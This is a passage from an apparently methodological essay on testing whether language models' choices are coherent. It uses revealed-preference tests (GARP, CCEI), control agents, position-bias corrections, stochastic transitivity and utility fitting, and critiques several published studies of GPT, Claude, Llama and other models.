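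For example, suppose there are two shopping days and 100 goods, half of which cost twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday and the other half twice as much on Tuesday as on Monday. A Tuesday basket with spending spread evenly over the goods would cost 25% more on Monday, because the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. A Tuesday basket is affordable on Monday only if at least two-thirds of the spending went on goods that were more expensive on Tuesday. To violate GARP, a shopper must spend at least two-thirds of the budget on the goods that are more expensive that day, on both days. With two goods, a random shopper does this a third of the time on each day, and so violates GARP one time in nine. With 100 goods, random amounts average out, much as 100 coin tosses rarely give 67 heads, so the shopper does this less than once in a thousand times on each day and less than once in a million on both.

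Crawford and Tian checked how quickly this happens with prices modelled on grocery records from about 2,100 households in Denver. With 10 budgets, more than 90% of possible behaviour passes once there are 9 goods. They then tried several remedies:

- More budgets help a little. With 20 budgets the 90% mark moves from 9 goods to 13, and even with 50 budgets, 95% of behaviour passes by 20 goods.
- More similar prices help more, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 budgets, halving the spread of the (logged) prices moves the 90% mark from 14 goods to 42.
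- Careful selection of budgets also helps. A design from experiments on people, which discards some of the smallest budgets, lets 60% of behaviour pass at 20 goods, against 99% for the grocery prices.
- Grouping the goods helps most. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, practically everything passes. If the tester assumes that preferences divide into six separate groups of four goods, at most 7% does.

Under the last remedy, a perfectly coherent agent can fail because its preferences don't divide into those groups. A fifth idea, which some experimenters use, is to choose each new budget so that the agent's previous bundle is exactly affordable. With 10 goods, this made the test weaker, and 97% of behaviour passed, compared with 77% under ordinary random prices.

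These figures depend on how the random shopper chooses. A shopper who spends the whole budget on one good picked at random has an even chance each day of picking one of the expensive goods. This shopper violates GARP a quarter of the time in the example above, whether there are two goods or 100. Language models can also have all-or-nothing habits, so the tester should try more than one kind of random shopper and report the highest pass rate.

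### The test of GPT-3.5

In the best-known use of these tools on a language model, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. There were four kinds of task, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 tasks of one kind, and each kind had 100 runs, making 10,000 tasks in all. A sample of 347 Americans took part in a parallel experiment.

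Between 81 and 95 of every 100 model runs satisfied GARP exactly, depending on the kind of task, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997 in all four. The test itself was a hard one to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random shoppers failed it. Net of chance, the scores were:

| Task | Pass rate minus random: GPT-3.5 | Same: people | CCEI minus random: GPT-3.5 | Same: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
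| Risk | 94.9 points | 60.8 points | 0.279 | 0.262 |
| Time | 88.9 points | 79.0 points | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| Sharing | 80.9 points | 52.1 points | 0.275 | 0.247 |
| Food | 91.9 points | 43.4 points | 0.281 | 0.244 |

The model leads clearly on pass rates but only slightly on the CCEI, because people broke the axiom often but usually by small amounts. The table also implies that a random shopper earns a CCEI of about 0.72 on this test, so a score of 0.75 would be almost no evidence of coherence. When Chen and colleagues quoted the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average CCEI in the sharing task fell from 0.997 to 0.698, slightly below what random choice earned in the original version.

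Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark from real behaviour, creating synthetic subjects by picking each choice at random from those that actual subjects had made. Between 95% and 99.8% of the synthetic subjects built from people's choices violated GARP, compared with only 8% to 26% of those built from the model's. Different people want different things, so a mixture of their choices is usually inconsistent, while the model's runs were so similar that mixing them usually caused no violation. The 100 runs are therefore closer to one subject measured 100 times than to 100 subjects.

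The main objection since then has been that the test was narrow. Andrews accepts that it was strong enough for its purpose but points out that it used two goods and relatively few budgets. Chen and colleagues had themselves listed the two goods as a limitation. The number of goods matters because, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, choices over two goods that never contradict each other in pairs automatically satisfy GARP. Longer cycles, in which no two choices conflict on their own, require at least three goods, so a two-good test cannot find an agent whose only fault is a longer cycle. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses 50 choices over three goods, a sensible pattern for a new test because it allows longer cycles without adding so many goods that everything would pass.

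A study of people gives another reason not to generalise from one kind of task. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored 1,055 shoppers on how consistent their choices were in an investment experiment and in two years of supermarket purchases. They found no correlation between the two scores.

### When the tester fits a utility function

Instead of checking an axiom, some testers fit a utility function to the agent's answers and report how well it predicts them, as Mazeika and colleagues did in *Utility Engineering*. A good fit can be as uninformative as a pass on an easy test, because random answers can also fit well. If an agent compares each pair of three options by tossing a coin, some ranking always matches at least two of its three answers, and the best ranking matches 92% of them on average.

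*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) offers a measure for this situation. The tester generates random datasets, finds the version of the model that best fits each one, and divides that version's error by the error of a naive rule with nothing to adjust. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness. A value near 0 means the model can fit almost anything, and a value near 1 means it fits random data hardly better than the naive rule. Selten's measure requires an exact match. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) notes that Selten's measure therefore rates every model with a few adjustable numbers as maximally strict, because such a model exactly matches only a vanishing fraction of possible data.

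A test can be easy to pass even when the model it fits has few adjustable numbers. Fudenberg and colleagues examined a version of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people value gambles, with only three adjustable numbers. It predicted people's valuations of 50 gambles almost as well as possible, but it also fitted made-up valuations well, provided they gave better gambles higher values. Much of its success on people therefore came from its flexibility. A tester who fits utilities to a language model's answers should also fit them to answers chosen by coin toss and publish how well they fit in each case.

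### Four control agents

The random shopper is one of several artificial respondents worth sending through a test. A control agent is a simple program whose behaviour the tester knows, so any surprising score must come from the test. It should answer the same prompts as the model and go through the same code that reads and scores the answers. Four are enough for most purposes:

| Control agent | Seven options, one question per pair, order and labels shuffled | 25 two-good budgets like those of Chen and colleagues |
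|---|---|---|
| Random | Circles in 25% of triples | CCEI of about 0.72, passes GARP 0.1% of the time |
| Constant: always answers "A", or always splits the money equally | Circles in 25% of triples | CCEI of 1 |
| Position-following: always takes what comes first | Circles in 25% of triples | CCEI of 1 if the same good always comes first, a clear failure if the order is shuffled |
| Noisy maximiser: follows a known utility function, with 5% slips | Circles in 4.75% of triples | Below 1 but well above 0.72, with the exact value from simulation |

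The perfect scores in the right-hand column are the most worrying. An agent that always splits its money equally between two goods behaves as if it were maximising the product of their quantities, which is a legitimate utility function, so GARP can't distinguish it from an agent that considered every price. Checking that the agent buys less of a good when its price rises doesn't help either, because a fixed sum buys less at a higher price. The equal splitter can be identified because its spending on each good never changes. Chen and colleagues' fitted preferences show that GPT-3.5 shifted spending towards the cheaper good in the original version of the tasks, so it was doing more than splitting equally.

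They suggest that the model fell back on equal splits when they reworded the prices, since "50-50" is a common phrase in text about sharing. The control agent shows that this can't be the full explanation, because a model that always split equally would have scored 1, and the real model scored between 0.70 and 0.90.

Pairwise tests have a similar problem. If the tester always lists each pair in alphabetical order, an agent that always picks the first option will rank the options alphabetically, with no circular preferences. Shuffling the order within each pair lowers that agent's score to the coin-tosser's, and asking about each pair in both orders makes the agent contradict itself on all 21 pairs. Labels need to be shuffled separately from positions, or an agent that always answers "A" will look the same as one that always picks the first option.

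The noisy maximiser guards against the opposite mistake, which is making the test too strict for any real agent. If it fails, the tester should loosen the cutoff or shorten the test before running it on a model. The noisy maximiser also helps the tester interpret the model's final score. An agent that has a fixed ranking but gets a share e of its answers wrong at random will, on average, make circles in e(1 − e) of its triples. If a model averages three circles per set of seven options, or 8.6% of the triples, solving e(1 − e) = 0.086 gives a slip rate of about 9.5%. The model is then as inconsistent as an agent of this kind that gets roughly one answer in ten wrong.

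## Fixing the wording and separating noise from inconsistency

A slip rate such as 9.5% treats every contradiction as a random mistake. But an agent may also contradict itself because the tester reworded the question, swapped the options or gave the agent a different role, or because its preferences change from one conversation to the next. If all of these vary at once, the tester can't tell which of them produced the score.

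### One wording or several

A tester can hold the framing fixed to check whether the agent is consistent within that framing. To find out whether the agent responds to the options themselves or to how they are described, the tester has to vary the framing on purpose.

A fixed framing is the simpler place to start. If the wording and the role never change, changes in them can't cause a circular preference, and testers don't have to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. But users won't phrase their requests as the tester did. An agent could rank seven options consistently under one wording, rank them in a different order under a paraphrase, and pass both tests.

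If the outcome list leaves out wording, two paraphrases of a choice offer the same outcomes, so an agent that picks A under one and B under the other counts as contradicting itself. This matters in practice because *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found that minor changes in how choices were presented could produce very different output.

An agent that answers two paraphrases differently may have noticed a real difference in meaning, since no paraphrase is perfect. A tester can ask colleagues beforehand whether a sensible person might answer the two wordings differently. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, adds another check. It puts four wordings to each of four models, with 4,000 comparisons per wording. One wording is about which film suits an audience rather than which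 is better, so it should produce a different ranking. A model that gives the same ranking under all four may not be reading the question.

Slips alone will cause some disagreement between wordings. An agent that slips on 5% of its answers will contradict itself on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of questions even when the tester repeats each question word for word. If its answers to two different wordings disagree at about the same rate, the wording made no difference. If they disagree on 30% of questions, the wording explains most of the disagreement.

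Roles need different treatment, because a role often changes what the agent is supposed to want. A model that recommends bonds to a retired client and shares to a 25-year-old has not contradicted itself. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. It adds that work governed by a strict protocol may call for a single ranking. A tester should therefore score each role separately and expect answers to agree across roles only where the role is irrelevant. For example, a model should name the same city as the larger of two whether it is playing a travel agent or a tax adviser.

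### What position bias does to a score

The position-following control agent, which always picks the first option, passes or fails depending on how the tester orders the options. This table compares it with a coin-tosser and an agent with a firm ranking under four designs:

| Design | Always picks the first option | Tosses a coin | Follows a firm ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair listed in one fixed order, such as alphabetical | No circles | Circles in 25% of triples | No circles |
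| Random order, one trial per pair | Circles in 25% of triples | Circles in 25% of triples | No circles |
| Both orders, results averaged | Looks indifferent | Looks indifferent | Clear preferences |
| Both orders, results kept separate | Reverses its choice on every pair | Reverses on half the pairs | Never reverses |

Only the design that keeps the two orders separate identifies the position-following agent.

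Real models often combine a preference with a position bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separate the two by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. Let d₁ be the log-odds of picking the first option when X comes first, and d₂ the log-odds of picking the first option when Y comes first. Then

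preference for X = (d₁ − d₂)/2 and position bias = (d₁ + d₂)/2.

Suppose a model picks X 88% of the time when X comes first, and Y 73% of the time when Y comes first. The log-odds of picking the first option are about 2 and 1. If the position bias is equally strong in both orders, the bias is 1.5 and the preference for X is 0.5, so without the bias the model would pick X 62% of the time. A tester who always listed Y first would conclude that the model preferred Y.

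The order in which two options are presented can change a model's whole ranking. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles and six sets of scenarios that ran from more to less severe. They presented every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario set. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation under one order and the second least bad under the other.

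### Whether capable models are more coherent or just less biased

Position bias complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability in models that must carry out the tasks they pick. In one experiment, the 20 models chose between two questions at a time from a set of 200, which covered ten categories and came mostly from the website Quora. In another, the pairs came from 180 occupational tasks in nine sectors, such as real estate and health care. The researchers cut off work on these tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models did not know this when they chose.

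Each model compared 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of tasks, with the two options in random order. The pairs form 2,400 triples of questions and 1,680 triples of tasks. A model's score is the share of triples in which its choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. On the questions, models that ranked higher on a general capability index had fewer cycles (r = −0.67).

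Several models had strong position biases. Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to choose the first of two equally attractive tasks as the second. With random order and one trial per pair, a model like this makes circles about as often as the coin-tosser. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick the same position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. On the questions, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60. On the occupational tasks, 13 remained and the correlation was only −0.25. If capability and circles were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong 42% of the time (p = 0.42). With all 20 models, the correlation on those tasks had ranged from −0.41 to −0.62 across the four other capability measures that covered every model.

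Five of the seven models removed from the task analysis were among the eight least capable, so their position bias may account for much of the original trend. But 13 models are too few to rule the trend out. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the true correlation could be zero or as strong as the one found on the questions.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because circular choices are "incoherent either way", whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. This is correct as a description of behaviour. A company whose purchasing agent picks whichever supplier comes first will still get inconsistent purchases.

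The reply is less convincing as an interpretation of the trend. Fewer circles could mean that capable models have more settled preferences, or only that they compare both options properly before answering. The circles that come from position bias also depend on how the tester shuffles the options. If Wang and colleagues had listed every pair in one fixed order, an agent that always picked the first option would have made no circles. A more useful report would give the share of answers that reverse when the options swap places and the share of circles that remain after correcting for order.

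Wang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates preferences separately from position bias. More capable AI models had stronger preferences by this measure, on both the questions (r = 0.51) and the tasks (r = 0.55). This supports the idea that their preferences are more definite. It can't show that their preferences are less circular, because the statistical model gives each option a single score, which rules out circular preferences by assumption.

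### Coherent about content, sensitive to presentation

Buchanan and Foster measured the two kinds of failure separately. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). One option might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

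The models did well on the economic content. After correction for position, all 12 consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When a model preferred X to Y and Y to Z, it also preferred X to Z between 85.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random choices.

The models did much worse on features that should not matter. One test offered the same portfolio under both letters, so a model with no position bias would give each letter half the probability. Buchanan and Foster scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split and 0.1 is a 95% to 5% split. Nine of the 12 models averaged below 0.1. Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.920, equivalent to a change of about 17% in those odds, to 0.122,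 equivalent to a fifteenfold change.

Buchanan and Foster point out that position bias between identical portfolios doesn't harm the investor, who gets the same portfolio either way. But when two portfolios are different and almost equally attractive, their order in the list may determine which one the investor gets.

Training can remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk and to ignore position, and the models' scores on identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to above 0.98. But on the test with a third portfolio, one of the two versions scored 0.800, below the original model's 0.920. A newer model with little position bias may therefore have had similar training, which need not have made its other preferences more consistent.

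### Transitivity when answers vary

Even with the framing fixed, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, because its software usually picks words at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The tester then has a probability for each pair of options instead of a single answer, so the test needs a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. P(a over b) is the probability that the agent chooses a when offered a and b.

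Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on the agent's majority choices. If the agent chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it must choose a over c at least half the time. The condition suits an agent that has one ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

The triangle condition suits an agent that may have different rankings at different times. It requires that

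P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

for every three options, in every order. To see why, suppose the agent always answers from some ranking. The rankings that put a above b and b above c must together account for at least P(a over b) + P(b over c) − 1 of its answers. All of them also put a above c, so P(a over c) must be at least that large.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that an agent's majority choices can be transitive even when no mixture of rankings could produce its choice frequencies, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 70% of the time. Its majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings could produce these frequencies, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 and a mixture can't exceed 1.

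Now take an agent that adopts the rankings abc, bca and cab a third of the time each:

| Ranking | a or b | b or c | a or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |
| Majority choice | a (2/3) | b (2/3) | c (2/3) |

Every row is a coherent set of answers, but the majority choices form a circle. Weak stochastic transitivity fails, while the triangle condition is just met, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, with one agent's changing rankings in place of the voters. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. Her combined choices look circular, although she follows a single sensible rule.

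Sampling error can also produce apparent violations. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's gambles experiment, six of the eight participants had choice frequencies that broke the triangle condition, but only one of those violations was statistically significant. In their own version, with 18 people and three sets of gambles, only 2 of the 54 results were significant violations, and both came from the same person. Standard significance tests are unreliable here because the best-fitting probabilities often lie on the edge of what the condition allows. Regenwetter and colleagues used a corrected test, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses the same problem for majorities.

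With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle condition always fit some mixture of rankings, but with six or more they may not. An indifferent agent that has to pick one of two options will choose each about half the time, which easily produces false majority circles in small samples. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference, and a tester can offer a language model the same answer.

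### Evidence that models mix rankings

Wasson and colleagues applied these conditions to their moral questions. They read each model's probabilities directly from the start of its answer, which avoids sampling error but measures the choice before any reasoning. They tested five models on six sets of scenarios in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of them (60%). Random answers about seven options would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. But only 8 sets (13%) followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and 13 (22%) fitted a mixture of rankings.

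Averaging made the models look much more coherent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's separate sets. Pooling answers can create a ranking that the agent never used, just as it can create a circle from three coherent rankings.

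Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, make a stronger case for mixtures of rankings. They had seven models compare 50 items in each of four areas, using four wordings and both orders: city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the circular answers, even with the wording and order fixed. A mixture often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did.

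The estimated number of rankings varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it was nearly five for the dilemmas, but that figure is doubtful because the method became less accurate in trials on artificial data with five rankings. Some of the estimated rankings may also exist only because a model answers differently when the wording or order changes.

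Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures fitted less often than single rankings, which seems to contradict this. This is probably because their mixture condition allows no mistakes, whereas Chawla and colleagues allow random answers within each ranking. For example, suppose an agent always ranks the options abc but answers wrongly 5% of the time on a against b and on b against c, and 40% of the time on a against c. It breaks the triangle condition because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 1.30, which is above the limit of 1.

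### Telling changing rankings from real inconsistency

You can't tell from choice probabilities alone whether an agent switches between coherent rankings or is really inconsistent. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows that an agent that always gives a circular set of answers can have almost the same choice probabilities as one that always gives a coherent set. Birnbaum's solution is to ask about all the pairs in one session and examine each complete set of answers.

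The following three agents each choose a over b, b over c and c over a two-thirds of the time:

| Agent | Circular sets, all three questions in one session | Circular sets, each question in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts abc, bca or cab at random for each session | 0% | 33% |
| Has circular preferences in every session, in one direction two-thirds of the time and the reverse otherwise | 100% | 33% |
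| Tosses a weighted coin for every answer | 33% | 33% |

If each question starts a new session, every answer is an independent draw, so all three agents have a (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 chance of producing a circle. Even the agent that is perfectly coherent within each session does worse than a fair coin, which produces a circle 25% of the time. Asking all three questions in one session completely distinguishes the agents.

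Real agents also make mistakes, so Birnbaum asks each question twice in a session and estimates the error rate from the reversals. If 18% of repeated questions get a different answer the second time, 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and the error rate e is 10%. Assuming every pair has that error rate, an agent whose ranking stayed the same throughout the session would produce circles in e(1 − e) = 9% of its sets, so circles in 30% of sets would be evidence of real inconsistency.

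The method assumes that the ranking stays the same throughout the session. Birnbaum checked this assumption in data from Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 people, sets of answers close together in time agreed more than sets far apart. This suggests that their preferences drifted gradually, so shorter sessions are safer.

With a language model, a session is a single conversation. If the tester starts a new conversation for every question, as Buchanan and Foster did, earlier answers can't influence later ones, but the tester can't tell the three agents in the table apart. If the tester asks all the questions in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and may copy them. The tester can put unrelated questions between repeats, and swap the labels and order when repeating a question so that copying a letter doesn't repeat the choice. In some runs, the tester can also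 edit the transcript to show the model choosing b over a when it had chosen a. If the model's later answers fit the planted choice as well as they fit the real one in unedited runs, the model is staying consistent with the transcript rather than with a ranking of its own.

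## Testing whether preferences carry over to new choices

A tester who has controlled the framing and measured the noise can fit a utility function to an agent's answers. The fit alone proves little, because a flexible function can also match random answers. If the function describes the agent, it should also predict choices the tester left out of the fit.

### Why prediction proves more than fit

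With three options, A, B and C, the best-fitting ranking matches 92% of answers chosen by coin toss, on average. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the opposite answer 5% of the time, scores only slightly higher, at 98%.

Suppose both agents chose A over B and B over C, and the tester hides their answers on the choice between A and C. Only one ranking fits the first two answers, and it predicts that both agents will choose A over C. The firm agent chooses A 95% of the time, and the coin-tosser chooses it 50% of the time.

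The easiest hidden choices to predict are new pairings of outcomes that the agent has already compared with something else. Choices are harder to predict when the tester alters an outcome, for instance by making it better. It is even harder to predict the agent's behaviour in a different activity, such as giving advice or writing an essay that could earn the outcome as a prize.

### New pairings of familiar outcomes

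In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested new pairings on a large scale. They reported using 500 outcomes (a later count found 510), ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually sampling ten answers per prompt. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

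They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and y has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8, the model predicts that the agent picks x with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%.

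Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model favoured one outcome across both orders of presentation, and transitivity by how often its preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle. They measured fit by how often the fitted utilities predicted the favoured outcome in comparisons held out of the fitting. All three scores improved with a model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

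The completeness score counts indifference as a shortcoming, although an agent may have good reason to be indifferent. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and always chose the car over $1,000. When the choice was between $3,000 and the car, it always answered "A", whichever was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better when answers are averaged over the two orders.

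High accuracy on new pairings can also come from easy questions. Almost any agent would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth, so one model's utilities may predict another model's answers. This matters more for more capable models, whose utilities resembled each other more closely. A tester can check for this by predicting each model's held-out choices from a different model's utilities. If a model's own utilities predict 94% of its held-out choices and the other model's predict 91%, only three percentage points reflect preferences particular to the first model.

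A utility function can predict most of an agent's choices and still be the wrong description of them. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than one. They had first tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires, for example, that an agent that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time picks A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven of their models violated this condition. But it follows from a single utility function only if every option's utility is equally noisy, and the statistical model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise, or spread, differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 6. An agent with this single utility function picks A over B 92% of the time but A over C only 63% of the time, which violates the condition.

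Circles among majority choices are stronger evidence, because no choice of spreads can produce them. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but picked the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

### Making an outcome better and asking again

Ajayi and colleagues set a harder test by changing the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it picks B over A+, its preferences are circular.

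They started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and removed any without a feature that could vary by degrees, such as laws that either pass or fail. For each of the remaining outcomes, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, which made a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about chronic pain, for instance, might run from slight relief to a complete cure. After human checkers had picked out 35 ladders for revision, GPT-5.5 audited all 146 in three ways:

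- It compared every pair of steps within each ladder, in both orders. The 123 ladders on which it chose the better step at least 95% of the time passed.
- It judged ten times whether each move up the ladder changed only the intended feature. This removed 22 ladders and left 124.
- It sorted each ladder's seven steps from a shuffled list. It got 109 ladders exactly right.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The second check was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright, and another 115 stayed in despite inconclusive results. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart, which could cause reversals that are due to flaws in the ladder.

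The main test paired each step of a ladder with the same 30 comparison statements, ten times in each order. That makes 4,200 questions per ladder and about 420,000 per model configuration. There were 16 configurations, nine with reasoning off and seven with it on. A ladder's win rates against one comparison statement form a curve with seven points, and each configuration produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes the strict measure (strict monotonicity) if it never falls.

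When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. This resembles Buchanan and Foster's finding that models reliably prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But their preference for the better step often failed to carry over to comparisons with a third outcome. Only 59.5% of the curves against outside statements passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

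Ajayi and colleagues also tested prediction. For each ladder, they fitted

log-odds of choosing the ladder statement = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c,

where t is the step, β is the effect of moving up one step, and γ_c allows for the appeal of comparison statement c. They fitted this to 80% of the combinations of step and statement and predicted the rest. Their accuracy measure is the probability that the formula gives a higher prediction to a random trial that the ladder statement won than to one that it lost. Chance is 50%, and the average score was 91.8%.

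Shuffling the step labels and repeating the whole procedure brought the average down to 66.4%. It stayed above 50% because the formula still captured which comparison statements were hard to beat. The 25-point drop is therefore a better measure of how much the steps matter than the 91.8%. But the steps and statements in the held-out questions had all appeared in the fit. A harder test would fit the formula to choices about steps 1 to 5 and use it to predict choices about steps 6 and 7.

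Scores did not rise steadily with model size. The small Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

Reasoning gave large gains only to the GPT-5.4 models. This table shows the six models tested both ways, with the share of curves that had a statistically significant upward trend:

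| Model | Never falls: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Upward trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

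With reasoning on, every model had fewer curves with an upward trend, including the five whose strict scores improved.

Results by subject are less reliable because the 100 ladders included only four on life and species, one on religion and three on personal freedom. With reasoning on, the average strict score was 89% for life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent on subjects where their training texts disagree.

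### Flat curves pass and noisy ones fail

The calculations below, which Ajayi and colleagues did not make, apply the earlier control agents to their design and reanalyse their published figures.

The strict measure allows ties, so a model can pass without reading the ladder. A model that always rejects the ladder statement gives it a win rate of 0 at every step. A model that always picks the first option gives it a win rate of one half at every step, because each statement comes first half the time. Neither curve ever falls, so both models would score 100%, higher than any real model.

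Suppose a model responds to every step, with true win rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%. With 20 independent trials at each step, it would pass only 19% of the time, because chance alone will usually produce a dip somewhere. With 200 trials per step, it would pass just over 90% of the time.

Both faults probably affect the published scores. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on has the highest strict score, 80.1%, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. Only 58.0% of the curves have a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. If both figures cover the same curves, at least 22.1% of them pass the strict test without a significant upward trend. Opus 4.6 also has the highest prediction scores with shuffled steps, about 76% with or without reasoning, so its choices depended heavily on which comparison statement it faced. Across all 16 configurations,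 the strict score and the share of upward trends are negatively correlated (r = −0.54).

GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, has the lowest score, 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues read its probabilities directly instead of counting its answers. These probabilities almost never tie exactly, so to pass they had to rise at all six steps up the ladder. A chatbot's win rates can pass by rising only once, as in 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The supplement attributes the low score to trends in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with the significant upward trends in 87.4% of the model's curves.

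### A score that requires both response and order

A trend test catches flat curves and tolerates small dips, but it also tolerates large ones. A model with win rates of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1 has a clear upward trend, although it always accepts step 3 and always rejects the better step 4. A better score would count a curve only if it meets two conditions:

- **Response.** The ladder statement wins more often at higher steps. The trend must be stronger than in 95% of trials in which the tester shuffles the answers among the steps.
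- **Order.** Any dips are small enough to be chance. The tester finds the closest curve that never falls, simulates 20 answers per step from it many times, and fails the real curve only if its dips are larger than those in 95% of the simulations.

The control agents show what each part contributes:

| Agent | Strict measure | Trend test alone | Response and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects the ladder statement | 100% | 0% | 0% |
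| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for every trial | 0.2% | About 5% | About 5% |
| Rises evenly from 20% to 80% | 19% | Nearly 100% | About 95% |
| Rises, but rejects step 4 after accepting step 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A flat curve should not count as incoherence either. Someone may prefer saving a city to any apartment in New York, however luxurious. The tester should report the share of flat curves separately and, if that share is large, replace the comparison statements with ones closer in value to the options being tested.

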